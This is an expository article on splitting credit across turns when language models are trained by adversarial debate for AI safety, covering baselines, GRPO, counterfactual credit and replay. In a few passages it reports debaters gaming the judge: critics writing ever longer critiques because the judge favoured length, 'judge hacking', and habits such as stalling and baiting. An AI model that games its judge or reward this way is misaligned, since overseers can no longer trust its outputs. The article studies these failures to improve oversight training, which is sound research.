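# Splitting credit across turns in adversarial multi-agent dialogues

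## One verdict for many turns: the problem and an example

In AI safety research, debate is a way of training language models. Two models, or two copies of one model, argue over an answer to a question, a judge decides who won, and training makes the winner's behaviour more likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for tasks where a person cannot tell whether an answer is good just by looking at it. They hoped that the person could still follow an argument about the answer, and that lying in a debate would be harder than refuting a lie. They left this to be tested in experiments.

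A debate ends in one decision, but each debater may have written several messages before it, and the training algorithm must set how strongly to reinforce each one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It is much older than language models and comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards rather than worked examples.

### How a debate trains a model

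In the original game, both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's preference can change after each statement, but the reward depends only on the final verdict.

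Recent experiments mostly use a lopsided version of debate in which one debater, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it, while the other, the critic, argues against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems with two turn orders: a proposal followed by a critique, or a proposal, a critique and a rebuttal. (A turn is one complete message by one debater.) Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, also ran a four-turn version in which the critic speaks last. The debaters can reason before they write, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

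The judge in these experiments is a language model too. Kenton and colleagues chose one weaker than the debaters, to imitate a future in which people or older models supervise systems more capable than themselves. Its weights stay fixed while the debaters learn. It reads the transcript and casts eight independent votes on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Penalties for exceeding a word limit are subtracted from these rewards.

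The two rewards always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward makes it zero-sum without changing either debater's best moves. The reward doesn't have to come from votes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses the probability that the judge assigned to each debater's side at the end of the debate. Here, "verdict" means either a share of votes or a probability.

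One model usually plays both roles, with a prompt specifying which one. This is self-play, the method behind the strongest Go and chess programs. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way on small games such as noughts and crosses and a simplified poker. They note that the main advantage of self-play is that whenever the model gets better in one role, it meets a stronger opponent in the other. The drawback is that each contest trains the same weights toward two opposing goals.

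Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that at deployment they keep only the proposer's first turn and discard the rest. The critique and rebuttal exist to make the training signal for that first turn more accurate. This makes it more important to divide credit well, because a scheme that improves the rebuttals but not the proposals does not improve the deployed output.

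### Reward, baseline and advantage

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent takes actions, each action changes the state of its environment, and the agent sometimes receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and learning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. In a debate, the policy is the language model, an action is a turn, and the state is the question plus the transcript so far. The reward is zero until the verdict. A rollout is one sampled run of a debate from a given point to the verdict.

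The learning step is simple in outline. The model plays many rollouts, and the algorithm then makes the text of the good ones more probable and the text of the bad ones less so. "Good" needs a yardstick, and the baseline supplies it: the reward that one would have expected anyway. What counts for learning is the advantage,

advantage = reward − baseline.

Suppose the proposer usually receives a reward of 0.60 on some question, and we use that as the baseline. If it receives 0.75 in one debate, the advantage is +0.15, and the algorithm reinforces what the proposer wrote. If it receives 0.45, the advantage is −0.15, and the algorithm makes what the proposer wrote less likely. Without the baseline, both rewards would be positive, so training would reinforce both debates, the better one somewhat more. The proposer would still learn the right behavior over a very large number of rollouts, but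 the updates would be much noisier.

Each role needs its own baseline because one role may have an advantage over the other. Liu and colleagues keep a running average of rewards for each role in each game. Without these averages, their models stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), on training models for social games, gives the same reason for separate baselines, explaining that a single shared one estimates both roles' expected rewards badly. Wells and colleagues run eight debates on each question and use each role's mean reward across that group as its baseline, which they subtract from each of that role's rewards.

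In a constant-sum game, a debate with verdict r gives the proposer a reward of r and the critic 1 − r. If the proposer's mean reward over the group is m, the proposer's advantage is r − m and the critic's is (1 − r) − (1 − m), which is m − r. These are equal and opposite, so any debate that reinforces the model's behaviour as proposer also discourages its behaviour as critic, with equal weight.

All of this yields one advantage per debater per debate, but it doesn't determine how to convert that advantage into credit for each turn. A turn's credit is the share of the training signal, positive or negative, that it receives.

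### Why the verdict does not say which turn earned it

Wells and colleagues run 512 debates in each training step. In their four-turn version, each step produces 2,048 turns but only 512 verdicts for evaluating them.

Pignatelli and colleagues describe credit as the influence of an action on an outcome, and stress that late, noisy feedback makes a lucky result hard to tell from an earned one. Many algorithms for language models do not separate the two. Zhang (2026) notes in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* that common methods give all tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) the same advantage, so one wrong step early in a long task gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. Debates have only two to four turns, compared with the dozens that a software agent may take, so one might expect the problem to be smaller.

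It shrinks less than the turn count suggests. *RTPO* (2026), which studies multi-turn agents, splits the advantage of a whole run into the turn's own contribution, the situation left by earlier turns, and chance afterwards. In eight debates on the same question, the proposals all answer that question, so comparing their rewards is reasonable, even if luck in later turns adds noise. The rebuttals have no common starting point. One has to defend a proposal in which the critic has found a real error, and it will probably lose however well the model writes it. Another follows a critique that concedes the point, so almost any rebuttal would win. Comparing each reward with the group's mean makes the first rebuttal look bad and the second look good, but neither result is a good measure of the rebuttal's quality.

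Another difficulty would remain even with more data, because the credit an action gets depends on what it is compared with. Zhang defines an action's credit as the difference in expected reward between that action and an alternative, when both are taken from the same state and continued in the same way. A rebuttal may have high credit compared with silence, zero credit compared with the model's average rebuttal, and negative credit compared with a frank correction of the mistake. The verdict doesn't determine which comparison is right, so whoever designs the training has to choose one.

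### What an opponent adds

When a single agent books a flight or repairs a program, all its actions serve one goal. In a debate, the opponent writes about half the transcript, and the opponent's reward rises exactly when the other debater's falls. In their theoretical study *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) write that one debater will endorse any shift in the judge's belief and the other will oppose it. So no turn counts as progress for both debaters. The constant-sum rule divides the verdict between them, but it doesn't determine how much of the proposer's 0.75 came from the proposer's own arguments and how much from the opponent's weak critique.

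The turns also depend on each other. Zhang calls this agent coupling, meaning that one agent's action changes the path another agent takes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this gives the critic a clear advantage, because the critic reads the proposal first and can fit the critique to it, whereas the proposer must write something that will survive any critique. The dependence also makes it harder to assign credit. If a better proposal is swapped into a finished transcript, the old critique may attack a line that is no longer there, so a fair test of the new proposal needs a new critique and then a new rebuttal.

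In self-play, the critic also changes during training, so the same rebuttal can earn different rewards at different stages. For example, the critics of Kenton and colleagues often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Liu and colleagues name this changing opposition as a source of noise in the rewards.

Speaking order also matters. Kovařík and Carey construct debates in which every new argument surprises the judge, so the judge sides with whoever spoke last and repeatedly swings from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other. With such a judge, the last turn appears to have won the debate by itself, regardless of its content.

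Debaters will learn whatever behavior the division of credit rewards, and when they face an opponent, this can include some unwanted habits. Stalling means adding or prolonging turns that do not advance the argument, for instance by making claims that take the other side many turns to refute. Baiting means inviting an attack to benefit from answering it. Piggybacking means getting credit for an advantage that the opponent's concession created.

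### A three-turn debate in numbers

For example, a proposer is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. In the first turn (P1), the proposer correctly answers 40 but leaves a step out of the working. In the second (C1), the critic objects that the proposer must have subtracted the multiples of ten twice, once with the even numbers and once with the multiples of five. In the third (P2), the proposer supplies the missing step: 100 − 50 − 20 + 10 = 40, where the final 10 adds back the multiples of ten.

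Suppose the judge could see any selection of these turns and estimate each time how likely the proposer is to be right. The debate and all its numbers are invented.

| Turns shown to the judge | Probability that the proposer is right |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| P1 | 0.70 |
| C1 | 0.40 |
| P2 | 0.55 |
| P1 and C1 | 0.30 |
| P1 and P2 | 0.75 |
| C1 and P2 | 0.50 |
| P1, C1 and P2 | 0.60 |

Ordinary debate training uses only the last row. The proposer receives 0.60, the critic receives 0.40, and the other seven values remain unknown. Three of those values correspond to earlier points in the actual debate. The judge would have started at 0.50, risen to 0.70 after the proposal and dropped to 0.30 after the critique, before the rebuttal raised the value to 0.60. A trainer could obtain these three by asking the judge for a value at each of those points. The remaining four correspond to transcripts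 that never existed, such as a critique and a rebuttal without a proposal. A judge model will return a number for those too, but it is less clear what the number means.

Shown by itself, the rebuttal raises the judge's probability from 0.50 to 0.55. Added to the proposal alone, it again adds 0.05, from 0.70 to 0.75. After both the proposal and the critique, it adds 0.30. Most of that effect depends on the critique, which had just lowered the probability by 0.40. One could say that the rebuttal won the debate, or that it partly repaired damage that a more complete proposal would have avoided. The final probability of 0.60 is compatible with both readings. Trainers can choose between them in at least four ways: give every turn the final verdict, compare each turn with something the debater might have said instead, average each turn's effect over all the orders in which the turns could arrive,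 or score each turn by its place in a graph of the arguments.

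## Giving every turn the final verdict

The simplest scheme is outcome-only credit, in which every turn of a debater receives that debater's final reward. If the judge gives the proposer 0.60, the proposal and the rebuttal both get 0.60, regardless of how much each contributed. This is mathematically sound because, averaged over enough debates, it changes the model in the direction that raises its expected verdict fastest. However, the updates from individual debates are noisy.

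### Where the shared reward comes from

Take the proposer in the three-turn debate, and hold the critic fixed for now. Let x be the question, and let π(text | context) be the probability that the model writes a certain text in a certain context. The probability of the whole debate is then

p = π(P1 | x) × π(C1 | x, P1) × π(P2 | x, P1, C1).

The proposer's expected reward, J, is the sum of p × r over all possible debates, where r is the verdict. Training needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights so that J rises fastest. Nobody can add up all possible debates, so the trainer needs a formula that a sample of debates can estimate. The identity ∇p = p × ∇log p supplies one:

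∇J = the average over debates of r × ∇log p.

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so ∇log p splits into one term per turn. The critic's term drops out because the critic stays fixed, and the frozen judge adds no term of its own. That leaves

∇J = the average over debates of r × [∇log π(P1 | x) + ∇log π(P2 | x, P1, C1)].

Each ∇log π term is the adjustment that makes that turn's text more probable, and the same r multiplies both. The shared reward follows from the definition of J, so the trainer doesn't have to assume that the two turns deserve equal credit. One debate gives a rough estimate of ∇J, but such estimates average out to ∇J, which is what "unbiased" means. The method is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992.

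In self-play the critic has the same weights as its opponent, so Liu and colleagues add a second sum, in which the critic's reward multiplies the terms for the critic's turns. Each sum is the gradient of one debater's reward with the opponent held fixed. The two rewards always add up to the same total, whose gradient is zero, so the combined update is not the gradient of that total. The update improves each role against its current opponent, but neither role is guaranteed better verdicts once the opponent has changed too.

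For example, suppose the model writes rebuttal A or rebuttal B with equal probability, and that A wins 60% of the time and B 40%. Let a single weight control the choice, so that ∇log π is +0.5 when the model writes A and −0.5 when it writes B. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Wins with A make up 30% of debates and push the weight by +0.5 each, wins with B make up 20% and push it by −0.5 each, and losses leave it unchanged. The average push is 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05, toward the better rebuttal, even though two in five pushes are toward B.

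Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward leaves that average at +0.05 but roughly halves the variance. The average stays the same because probabilities add up to one. Any change that makes some texts more likely makes others less likely by the same total, so a constant multiplied by ∇log π averages to zero. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this as textbook variance reduction. The baseline can differ from turn to turn, as long as it depends only on what came before the turn.

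### Turns that cannot change the verdict

Now suppose the choice is whether to open a turn with "Thank you", which has no effect on the judge's verdict. Both versions win half the time. With the baseline of 0.5, a win after opening with "Thank you" pushes the weight by +0.25, and a loss pushes it by −0.25. Every debate therefore moves the weight, even though the average push is zero.

Pernot and Retault (2026) prove this in general in *Drowning in Routine*. They call a situation routine if every action the model might take leads to the same distribution of final rewards. In a routine situation, outcome-only credit contributes nothing to the expected update but still adds variance. A method with access to the true expected reward before and after each turn would give such a turn exactly zero credit every time.

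The variance of the noise grows in proportion to the number of turns, so its typical size grows with the square root. If one weight controls the greeting in every turn, its typical random push is 0.25 with one turn, 0.5 with four and 1.0 with sixteen. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives linear growth in variance for turns in general, assuming that the final reward is only weakly correlated with any one turn's ∇log π term, and that these terms are roughly uncorrelated with one another and similar in size. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the accumulation to a random walk. It also applies the argument to single tokens, so a long message adds more noise than a short one.

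By this estimate, letting the proposer write a rebuttal as long as the proposal doubles the variance of the proposer's update. Running twice as many debates would cancel the increase, which is a large but manageable amount of extra computation. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate, in which the variance of the final reward can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A debate verdict can't behave this way, because it is a share of votes between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25 however long the debate runs.

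Pernot and Retault argue that the harm from giving every turn the final verdict depends on decision density, the fraction of turns that can affect the reward, and not on length alone. They tested this in an artificial task where a small neural network picks one correct door at certain points and makes choices without consequences in between. They compared outcome-only credit with credit based on the exact expected reward at each turn, and measured the ratio of signal to noise in the updates. The ratio for turn-level credit was 2.3 times as high when every choice mattered, and 17.4 times as high when only one in 51 did. The effect on training was much smaller. When they estimated the expected rewards by sampling, the two methods learned equally fast if every choice mattered, and outcome-only credit needed about twice as many training steps if one in 51 did. They ran no language models, so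 the size of the effect in a real debate is unknown.

A debate of two to four turns is probably near the dense end, where outcome-only credit works well. It can move away from that end if turns become routine, as a rebuttal does once the critic has conceded. If the judge always sided with the last speaker, every turn would be routine and neither debater would learn anything from the verdicts.

### Comparing debates on the same question

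To use the formula, a trainer needs a number for the baseline. One option is to train a second network, a value model, to predict the reward from the transcript so far. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that this network is typically about as large as the model in training, and hard to make accurate when the only reward comes at the end. It introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without one. The steps are:

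1. Sample a group of outputs for the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. Compute the reward of each output, and the mean and standard deviation of the group.
3. Subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Use the result as the advantage of every token in that output.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an output's advantage then depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs from the same prompt. Hard questions do not count against the model, because every output in the group answers the same question.

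For debates, the group is a set of debates on one question. Each debate's own reward is part of the group mean, so subtracting the mean shrinks the average update to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight. RLOO, a related method, undoes this by multiplying by 8/7. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives RLOO's formula alongside GRPO's.

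Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Suppose eight judge votes decide each of eight debates. On one question, the proposer's rewards are 0.75 twice, 0.50 four times and 0.25 twice, so a debate that scored 0.75, two votes above the mean, gets an advantage of 1.41. On another question, seven debates score 0.50 and one scores 0.625, and that single extra vote gives the debate an advantage of 2.65. If the judge's votes are partly random, a debate that gained one vote by chance can therefore get the largest advantage in the batch. The division also gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards are close together, so the update no longer points exactly along ∇J. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reports that the division has repeatedly made training more stable in practice, although theorists had not explained why. If all eight debates get the same reward, every advantage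 is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### A baseline for each role

GRPO was designed for one model writing one answer. With two debaters, a trainer could pool all the rewards on a question and use one mean for both roles. In a constant-sum debate that mean is always 0.5, which works badly when one role usually wins.

Suppose the critic wins most debates, with a mean reward of 0.80 against the proposer's 0.20, and each role's rewards have a variance of 0.01. Against the pooled baseline, the proposer's average advantage is −0.30 and the critic's is +0.30, so training discourages almost every proposal, good or bad, and reinforces almost every critique. Over a very large sample these offsets cancel out, as any constant would, but in a finite sample they add noise. The average squared advantage is 0.01 + 0.30² = 0.10, ten times what it would be with each role's own mean as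 the baseline. Both baselines give the same useful signal about which proposals did better than others.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, give the general formula. If role k has mean reward μₖ and variance σₖ², and the shared baseline uses mean μ and variance σ², the average squared gradient for that role scales mainly with

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ².

The further a role's mean is from the shared mean, the larger its updates are. In the debate above, dividing by σ² would hide the problem because the pooled variance is also 0.10. The updates would be normal in size, but nine-tenths of the average squared advantage would come from the difference between the roles.

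The running averages that Liu and colleagues keep for each role avoid this problem. They call the method role-conditioned advantage estimation, and after each game they compute

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, and advantage = R − b,

where b is the running average, R is the reward just received and α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. When the model stopped reasoning without these averages, its output shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a bare move such as "bet", and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With role baselines the score rose from 40% to 47%. The comparison runs had no baseline at all, however. The experiment therefore shows that self-play needs a baseline, but it can't show that two are better than one.

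Feng and colleagues did make that comparison, with teams of cooperating agents. Replacing a shared baseline with one per agent raised average accuracy by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search tasks. Much of the search gain comes from one setup with separate 7-billion-parameter models, where the agents trained on a shared baseline had learned to stop searching altogether. When one 7-billion-parameter model played all the roles, as in self-play debate, search accuracy rose only from 41.5% to 42.5%. The arithmetic is therefore a stronger reason to use separate baselines in debate than these experiments.

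A running average suits games like noughts and crosses, which always start from the same board. Debate questions differ in difficulty, so it makes more sense to take the mean separately for each role and each question.

### The example, and the main objection

In the three-turn debate, let the baseline be 0.50 for both roles. The proposer received 0.60, so P1 and P2 each get +0.10. The critic received 0.40, so C1 gets −0.10.

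These numbers don't match how each turn affected the debate. The rebuttal recovered a case that stood at 0.30, yet it gets no more credit than the incomplete proposal that put the case at risk. Training discourages the critique, even though it lowered the proposer from 0.70 to 0.30. *From Outcomes to Actions* attributes this kind of mismatch to GRPO's baseline. GRPO uses the expected reward at the start for every later step, which is reasonable for a single answer but inaccurate once the situation has changed.

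Suppose the judge's probability at each point equals the average final verdict of debates that continue from there. Each turn can then have its own baseline, while the final reward stays the same.

| Turn | Proposer's expected verdict before the turn | Credit with a fixed baseline of 0.50 | Credit with the turn's own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| C1 | 0.70 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
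| P2 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.30 |

The critic could expect only 0.30 when it began to write and ended with 0.40, so the sign of its credit flips. Both columns are still unbiased, and over many debates they train the same behaviour. Suppose half the rebuttals the model might write after C1 end at 0.60 and half at 0, which gives the expected 0.30. With the fixed baseline, the good rebuttals get +0.10 and the bad ones −0.50. With the turn's own baseline, they get +0.30 and −0.30. The gap between good and bad rebuttals is 0.60 either way, and it determines what the model learns on average. The fixed baseline gives good rebuttals little credit but makes up for it by penalising bad ones heavily, and it needs more samples of both to train the same behaviour.

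Zeng and colleagues object that a shared advantage treats all actions as equally responsible for success or failure. They trained a model to answer questions after at most one Wikipedia search. Versions with one advantage for the whole run gave exactly the right answer 20–30% of the time, compared with 50% for a version with a separate advantage for each turn. That version could rely on an automatic check of whether the search results contained the answer. A critique in the middle of a debate has no such check, so a trainer who wants to score it separately must find another measure, which may be wrong.

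Outcome-only credit avoids that risk because it adds no objective besides the verdict. If debaters trained this way pick up a bad habit that reliably earns reward, the reward comes from the rules of the game or from the judge. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, for example, critics without a word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question, because the judge favoured length. A more precise but equally unbiased way of dividing the credit would have taught them the same habit with less noise. Changing the game by adding a limit of at most 150 words helped.

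This defence applies to the plain form of the scheme. Discounting and length normalisation, two common additions, change what training rewards. The defence also covers only habits that increase reward on average. In a finite run, a useless phrase that appears by chance in several winning debates becomes more common, and the model may keep it because later debates raise and lower its probability at random instead of steadily removing it.

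## Counterfactual credit: comparing a turn with what might have been said

Outcome-only credit gave the rebuttal in the three-turn debate no more credit than the incomplete proposal it rescued. Counterfactual credit tries to improve on this by estimating how the verdict would have changed if one turn had been different. Prefix differences compare the debate up to and including the turn with the debate stopped just before it. Leave-one-out credit compares the finished transcript with the same transcript minus the turn. Fixed-prefix resampling compares the turn with other messages the debater could have written at the same point. These methods can give very different results. In the example, the critic earns 0.40, 0.15 or 0.05, respectively, for the same critique.

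### Three calculations for one debate

A prefix difference is the change in the judge's probability from just before a turn to just after it. Leave-one-out credit is the change in the verdict when the trainer deletes one turn from the finished transcript. Both are calculated from the invented probabilities in the first section. The figures are from the proposer's side, so a negative number is a gain for the critic.

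| Turn | Prefix difference | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 |
| C1 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 | 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15 |
| P2 | 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30 | 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30 |
| Sum | +0.10 | +0.25 |

Prefix differences always add up to the total change in the judge's probability, because each turn starts from the value at which the previous one ended. Leave-one-out credits may not. If a proposer gives two arguments and either alone would have convinced the judge, deleting one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. If the judge needs both, deleting either loses the debate, so each gets full credit for the same win. In the example, the credits add up to 0.25, although the judge's probability changed by only 0.10. Shapley values restore the right total by averaging each turn's effect over all orders in which the turns could be added. A wrong total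 may matter little for training, since the learning step only needs a turn's credit to rank it correctly against other things the debater could have written there.

Fixed-prefix resampling compares a turn directly with its alternatives. The trainer keeps the transcript up to that turn, samples several alternative turns, plays each debate to the end and compares the verdicts. Suppose four critiques written after P1, including the actual one, lead to final verdicts of 0.60, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.80. The actual critique led to 0.60, and the mean is 0.65. Since the critic wants a low verdict, the actual critique gets a credit of +0.05, which means it was slightly better than the critic's average at that point.

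This is far less than the 0.40 that the prefix difference gives the critic, for two reasons. The prefix difference compares the critique with silence, and almost any critique lowers a judge's confidence in a proposal. It also excludes the effect of the rebuttal, so the critic keeps full credit for a doubt that the proposer later removes.

Given enough samples, the two methods would agree if the judge's probability at each point equalled the average final verdict of debates that continue from there. A prefix difference would then equal the turn's advantage. But a judge estimating how likely the proposer is to be right isn't forecasting the rest of the debate. Zhang therefore treats scores from judges and learned value models as proxies until someone has checked them against real continuations. In the example, the judge was at 0.70 after P1, and the four finished debates averaged 0.65. That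 gap could easily be chance in four debates, but over hundreds it would mean that the judge fails to anticipate critiques.

Another option is to train a model to make the forecast. RUDDER, a 2019 method that Zhang describes, learns to predict the final reward from a partial run and credits each step with the change in the prediction. A later method, IGPO, uses the change in the logarithm of the success probability. With the logarithm, the two debaters' credits no longer cancel. P1 would give the proposer ln(0.70/0.50) = +0.34 and the critic ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51.

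Another shortcut is to sample alternatives from the same point but score them immediately, without playing them out. *TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) does this for models that revise an answer several times against an automatic checker, so that later revisions don't affect the score. But when the original attempt and all its alternatives fail the check, they all score zero, even if one contained the repair that later led to success. In such cases, *TCPO* uses later scores instead. The same problem can arise in a debate, where a proposer who admits a slip may lose some of the judge's confidence at once and win it back a turn later.

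### Difference rewards and COMA

These ideas are older than language models. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), asked how to reward many separate learners so that together they achieve a common goal. If each one simply receives the common score, G, it can hardly detect the effect of its own choices among everyone else's. Their answer was a family of rewards of the form

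reward to one learner = G − (a term that does not depend on that learner's move).

Because the learner can't influence the subtracted term, any move that raises its reward also raises G. Later work calls these difference rewards.

One member of the family is the wonderful life utility. It subtracts, from the group's actual score, the score the group would have got if the learner had made some fixed move instead, often a "null" move that amounts to removing the learner. Another is the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average score over all the moves the learner might have made. Leave-one-out credit resembles the null-move version of the wonderful life utility, and fixed-prefix resampling is a sampled form of the aristocrat utility.

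Wolpert and Tumer compared versions of the wonderful life utility in a simulated game in which players choose a night to visit a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. Replacing a player's move with an average of all its possible moves almost always worked better than removing the player. The aristocrat utility depends on the learner's own probabilities, so they did not simply use that. Once the learner starts to pursue it, those probabilities change and the reward is no longer the right one.

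Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, found a way around this for neural networks that control the units of an army in the video game StarCraft. They also wanted to avoid two practical problems with difference rewards: each agent needs an extra simulation, and it is often unclear what the default move should be. Their method, COMA, trains a value model Q(s, u) to predict the total future reward when the agents together take actions u in state s. The advantage of agent a is then

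Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) × Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′)).

The sum runs over every action u′ that agent a could have taken. τᵃ is what the agent has seen and done so far, πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) is the probability that it would choose u′, and u⁻ᵃ is the other agents' actions, held fixed. The sum is therefore the average value of the agent's options. It doesn't depend on the option the agent took, so, like any other baseline, it leaves the average update unchanged. This removes the circularity that troubled Wolpert and Tumer.

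The formula works well for the last turn of a debate. For P2, it gives the same credit as the turn's own baseline did in the previous section.

Counterfactual credit suits earlier turns less well. A StarCraft unit picks from a short list of actions, and one pass through the network gives a value for each, but nobody can list every critique a language model might write. StarCraft units also act simultaneously, so it makes sense to change one unit's action and hold the others fixed. In a debate, the opponent reads a turn before replying, so changing the turn could also change the reply.

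### Cutting a turn out of a conversation

Deleting C1 from the example leaves the rebuttal answering an objection that nobody raised. The judge's probability for such a transcript partly measures how the judge reacts to a conversation with a missing turn.

Wolpert and Tumer (2011) discuss an early form of this problem in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*. They call the deletion of a move "fictional" because the system may be unable to produce the altered history. This was an advantage for them because they studied traffic in computer networks, where a formula gives the whole network's performance under any set of loads, real or not. They could therefore evaluate a deletion without simulating what would have happened next.

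However, their proof that the wonderful life utility is safe requires the trainer to remove a move together with everything it affected, which in a debate normally means every later turn. Removing C1 and P2 leaves only P1, at 0.70, so the critic gets 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10. The same rule gives P1 +0.10 and P2 +0.30. These are the same credits as in the previous section, where each turn had its own baseline. The theory of difference rewards therefore supports subtracting the judge's probability just before the turn from the final verdict, but not removing a single turn from the middle of the debate.

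If the trainer deletes only C1, the rebuttal stays, even though C1 influenced it. Suppose a different critique also leads to a verdict of 0.60 but draws a much clearer explanation from the proposer. With this critique deleted, the judge would be at 0.90 instead of 0.75. The critic's leave-one-out credit doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, although the verdict is the same and the critic has only helped its opponent write something more convincing.

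One remedy is to delete the turn and replay what followed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of models in which one thinks and the other solves. It credits an agent with the difference between the pair's result and the result without that agent.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing a message makes the later speakers read something they would never normally see, and that collecting more samples doesn't correct for this. They measured the effect with three cooperating agents on 150 mathematics problems. For each problem, they replaced the first agent's message with nothing, replayed the rest, and compared the result with the average over four messages the agent might really have written. On a subset of 52 problems, where the first message strongly influenced the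 final answer and the four alternatives differed in value, the two results differed by 0.20 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, though some of that is sampling noise. The differences went in both directions, and their signed mean was +0.02.

These errors harm training less than their size suggests. As Chen and colleagues point out, the error at a given point is the same for every message the agent might have written there, so it does not change their ranking. Deleting a turn and replaying the rest therefore gives a valid baseline, though possibly a poor one, and the credits of turns at different points in the debate are hard to compare. Deleting a turn but keeping the old replies does not give a valid baseline.

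Deletion works best when no message answers another, because removing one then leaves no stray replies. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) tests it by removing one solution from a pool and rerunning the model that reads the pool and writes the final answer. Some solutions with wrong answers helped the model, and others harmed it. A wrong solution can, for instance, contain a useful equation followed by an arithmetic error. In debate, too, all these forms of credit measure a turn's effect on the verdict, whether or not the turn is correct.

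Fixed-prefix resampling never produces a broken transcript, because the debaters could have written every debate it compares. But changing the critique also changes the rebuttal, so the new verdict reflects both changes. This combined effect is the right quantity for training the critic, since a good critique has to hold up after the reply. It is a poor measure of how good the original rebuttal was, so to judge that, the trainer has to resample again from just after C1.

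### When a replay measures credit

Zhang proves two results about what such comparisons can establish. They use the definition of credit from the first section, the average difference in reward between the turn the debater wrote, a, and an alternative, a′:

Δ = average of [R(a) − R(a′)].

The trainer has to specify a set of alternatives to draw a′ from and a protocol for the rest of the debate. The protocol sets who writes the remaining turns, how long the debate runs, which judge decides it, and how randomness is handled.

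If the trainer restores the same state before playing each version, and both versions follow the protocol, the average difference in the sampled rewards is an unbiased estimate of Δ that requires no predictions.

The estimate holds only for that protocol, though, and in a debate the opponent is part of the protocol. Suppose, for simplicity, that the alternatives to C1 lead to an average verdict of 0.67 against each of two proposers. The first proposer always supplies the missing step after C1, the verdict is 0.60, and C1 gets a credit of about +0.07. The second never supplies it, the verdict is 0, and C1 gets +0.67. Each figure is correct for its own opponent, but in self-play the opponent changes with every update, so earlier credit estimates may be out of date.

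Restoring the state is easier with text than in most of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues argue that if every agent reads only recorded text, the record is the complete state, and a trainer can return to any point in it. Debates come close to this, the main exception being the private reasoning that debaters may do before each turn. If the proposer can still see its notes from P1 when it writes P2, those notes are part of the state, so the trainer must save and restore them even though the critic and the judge never read them.

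Even the complete text may not restore a model's exact state. A language model stores intermediate results as it writes, and recomputing them from the text can give slightly different numbers. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how this affects credit for single tokens at points where the model was nearly undecided. Restarting from the text changed the credit estimate 14 to 28 percentage points more often than an exact repeat did. The problem is probably smaller for whole turns, since a debater usually starts a turn by reading the transcript afresh anyway. But exact repeats also disagreed with each other on 9% to 23% of the estimates, so a single replay is unreliable even if the trainer restores the state exactly.

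Zhang's negative result is that trainers who only study old transcripts, without replaying anything, may be unable to tell whether a turn helped or hurt. The proof is a small example. In a debate version of it, half of all debates go before judge X and half before judge Y. The proposer knows which judge it has, but the log doesn't record the judge. The proposer always stands firm in front of X and always concedes a minor point in front of Y, and it wins every time.

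There are at least two explanations for this log:

- Standing firm would have won before both judges, while conceding wins only before Y. Standing firm is then better by 0.5 on average.
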